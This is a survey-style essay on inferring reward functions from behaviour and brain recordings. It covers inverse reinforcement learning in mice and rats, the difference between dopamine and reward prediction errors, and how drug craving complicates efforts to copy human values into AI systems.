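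Preferences can remain uncertain even when a bias is well understood. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied agents that discount future rewards non-exponentially, as people seem to. They proved that such an agent's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about its reward function to work out the agent's best course of action.

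### Reward functions that change

Animals' goals change as they get tired, full or curious, so a method that assumes a single unchanging reward function will blend those goals together. Some researchers therefore let the inferred reward change gradually. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) instead divides behaviour into separate intentions, each with its own reward function. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, add a memory of what the animal has recently done.

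*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network to learn when an animal switches intentions. The researchers applied it to ten thirsty mice that had explored a dark labyrinth of 127 locations for seven hours. Water was available in one place, at most once every 90 seconds. The method found three reward functions, which the researchers named water, home and explore. It predicted new behaviour better than Ke's method, giving the mouse's actual move a typical probability of about 52%, compared with 48%.

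The number three was partly the researchers' choice. They picked it because the labyrinth had two obvious goals, more intentions added little, and Ke's team had also used three. A mouse with one homeostatic reward function might also look for water when thirsty and go home when it had drunk enough. An observer who couldn't measure thirst might describe this as switching between reward functions.

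If someone occasionally craves a drug, a switching method might find a "drug" intention with a high reward. That intention would correctly predict when the person looked for the drug, but an engineer who copied all the intentions would make the craving one of the AI's goals.

These methods also work best in small environments. With Ke's approach, remembering just two locations in the labyrinth requires considering 127 × 127 = 16,129 combinations. Sheng's network avoids this, but still assumes a limited set of locations and actions. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) can model freely moving mice, but its method for recovering their rewards is practical only with a limited number of distinct states.

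### Looking inside the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show why it might help to look inside an agent. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is even stronger. She calls his bet, a decision that could come from either of two opposite motives. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he has the better cards.

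If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether she had used the cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate her chances. But this works only if the parts of the program represent what their names suggest. Nothing in the brain has a label, so neuroscientists have to work out which signal, if any, represents reward.

In *NeuRL*, Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues (2022) tried to connect inferred rewards with brain activity. Rats held down a lever for 1.6 seconds until they felt a vibration, then had 0.6 seconds to let go and earn sugar water. The researchers inferred a reward for holding or releasing the lever at each moment. They then trained a model to predict this reward from the activity of about 30 neurons in each of two rats, in a brain area that helps to plan movements.

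The model predicted the correct fifth of a second for the lever release in 36% of one rat's trials and 44% of the other's. A neural network that went straight from brain activity to action did so in 21% and 34%. When Kalweit's team silenced some of the model's neurons, the model released the lever later. Four other rats also released it later when the researchers silenced similar neurons in their brains.

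These are useful results about how rats prepare a movement, but Kalweit and colleagues go too far in claiming to infer the "true" reward function. Their method finds rewards that exactly reproduce whatever behaviour it is given. If a rat often let go too early because it misjudged the time, the method would assign a reward to letting go early. Adding recordings from neurons that control the movement wouldn't correct this, because those neurons would be active for the mistake too.

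### What dopamine adds

Dopamine seems to be better evidence. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) used recordings of mice exploring an arena without explicit rewards. The recordings included the mice's behaviour, divided into ten actions such as sniffing and grooming, and dopamine levels in part of the striatum. Jeffrey Markowitz and colleagues had already shown that a simulated agent rewarded with these dopamine levels would move between actions much as the mice did.

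Wu's team inferred rewards from behaviour alone and compared them with dopamine levels. The correlation was about 0.3, so the inferred rewards accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in average dopamine. Their method also estimated how much the reward varied between occasions, and the best version matched the spread of dopamine levels fairly well. But they had chosen a lopsided distribution for that version because earlier research suggested that dopamine varies that way. They don't claim to have found the one true reward function.

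Even a perfect match wouldn't show that dopamine is the reward. Suppose it is really the prediction error, δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*), with the value estimates *V* held fixed. If one adds up the discounted errors over a long series of steps, nearly all the value terms cancel:

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … − *V*(*s*₀)

The last term depends only on where the agent started, so no later action can change it. An agent that maximised δ would therefore make the same choices as one that maximised *r*. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved a more general version of this in 1999. This means a simulated mouse could behave realistically whether its designers had given it the reward or the prediction error to maximise.

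Rewards and reward prediction errors would give very different lists of what a mouse finds rewarding. If a mouse had been trained to expect juice after a tone, anyone who mistook the errors for rewards would conclude that the mouse valued the tone and not the juice.

Drugs make the problem worse. In the earlier example, suppose the drug's real reward is 0.8 and its chemistry adds a dopamine surge of 2.4. The first unexpected dose would then produce a signal of 3.2. If dopamine instead tracks 'wanting', a drug cue could produce a signal of 0.8 × 4, also 3.2. Real recordings don't come in these units, but choices and dopamine could still give exactly the same value for the drug. A researcher might take the match as confirmation of that value, although neither had measured pleasure.

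Repeated dopamine recordings could reveal a surge that a drug causes chemically, because the surge wouldn't fade as the person came to expect the drug. But if craving works by multiplying an accurate estimate of the drug's value, the recordings wouldn't reveal it, because an accurate estimate produces no prediction errors.

### What reward could be in a person

There may also be no single correct answer. In a computer program, the reward function is whatever the programmer wrote. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, ask what takes its place in animals, which have no programmer. They discuss theories in which an animal tracks its current state and the state it wants, and tries to reduce the distance between them in several respects at once. These theories extend homeostatic reward from bodily needs to goals.

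In a talk with the same title, Juechems (2020) argued that defining one reward function for all of an agent's goals is often impractical, since the usefulness of an action varies with time and context. The agent may have to generate its own rewards. If so, an engineer would need to copy the process that sets a person's goals, not just the rewards the person has at one moment. That process could also go wrong. If heavy drug use shifted the desired state, as it may shift homeostatic set points, then under the theory the next dose would be a genuine reward.

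*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares two common accounts of what reward is. One is that reward consists of innate signals, triggered by things like food, sex and injury. This fits the learning equations well, but it makes love and science merely ways of getting those signals, and implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them. The other is that reward means achieving our goals, including ones we acquire, such as the well-being of our children. But something must guide us in learning new goals, and it can't be the goals we haven't learned yet.

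He proposes that reward signals are evidence about something else, which he calls basic value. A pleasant taste is evidence that food is good for us in some way, just as the light reaching our eyes is evidence of how far away an object is. The reward signal from a drug would be like an optical illusion, and a rational agent that knew where the signal came from would ignore it. We can also correct our values by thinking, as when someone reads that a doughnut contains 600 calories and wants it less.

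This explains well why people can see a drug's reward as misleading. It doesn't explain why they so often take the drug anyway, though optical illusions also persist after we know about them. De Font-Reaulx accepts that learning can fail when the evidence is systematically misleading, for example if what matters is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

A harder problem is how to identify basic value. He defines it by its role in the mind, which is to regulate motivation in proportion to its size. Craving also regulates motivation, so it isn't clear from this definition why we should treat craving as a distortion of value rather than part of it.

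### Telling the explanations apart

Some experiments could distinguish the three explanations of the drug user's choices. The table shows how often the person would choose the drug if offered much better food, worth 5, and how often they would choose it over the original food with no drug cues around, assuming that craving then disappears completely.

| Explanation | Much better food, cues present | Original food, no cues | Pleasure from the drug |
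|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure of 3.2 | 14% | 90% | more than from the original food |
| Pleasure of 0.8, craving multiplies by 4 | 14% | 45% | slightly less |
| Pleasure of 0.8, craving decides 82% of the time | 82% | 45% | slightly less |

Better food distinguishes the third explanation from the other two, and removing the cues distinguishes the first. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann because the table assumes that only these three explanations are possible. Someone could object that the person simply enjoys the drug more in familiar surroundings.

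Some evidence supports the second explanation. *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving* reports a study of people with opioid use disorder, tested shortly after their regular medication and again about 24 hours later. When they felt more craving, they would pay more for foods and other products that they associated with their drug use, but not for other products they liked just as much. The effect was larger for larger quantities, which suggests that craving multiplies a product's value rather than adding a fixed amount to it. For example, if craving added 2.4 to a value of 0.8, doubling the quantity would raise the total from 3.2 to 4. If craving multiplied the value by 4, doubling the quantity would raise the total from 3.2 to 6.4.

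But hunger also makes people pay more for food, and hungry people do enjoy food more. The researchers would need to measure pleasure at the same time to show that craving had raised the price people would pay but not their enjoyment. Facial reactions are the best measure of pleasure from tastes, but no similar test exists for an injected drug. People can report how much they enjoyed the drug, as the cocaine users did, but such reports can mix enjoyment with eagerness for more.

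An engineer would also need to know people's considered preferences, because someone who gets a pleasure of 3.2 from a drug may still be determined never to take it again. Researchers could ask people, while they are calm and far from any cues, to choose for their future selves, as drinkers do when they decide to take disulfiram. Even these preferences aren't completely stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of the questions can change what people say about their values.

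The wiring of the hypothalamus could show what the innate reward function responds to. If circuits there responded strongly to the drug's effects on the body and passed this signal to the dopamine neurons, the drug would be triggering a reward that the brain computes. If dopamine rose but those circuits did not respond, the drug would be bypassing them. An AI that copied only those circuits would then have no special attraction to the drug. Researchers can already trace and switch on such circuits in mice, but their methods are much less precise for people, whose values they most want to copy.
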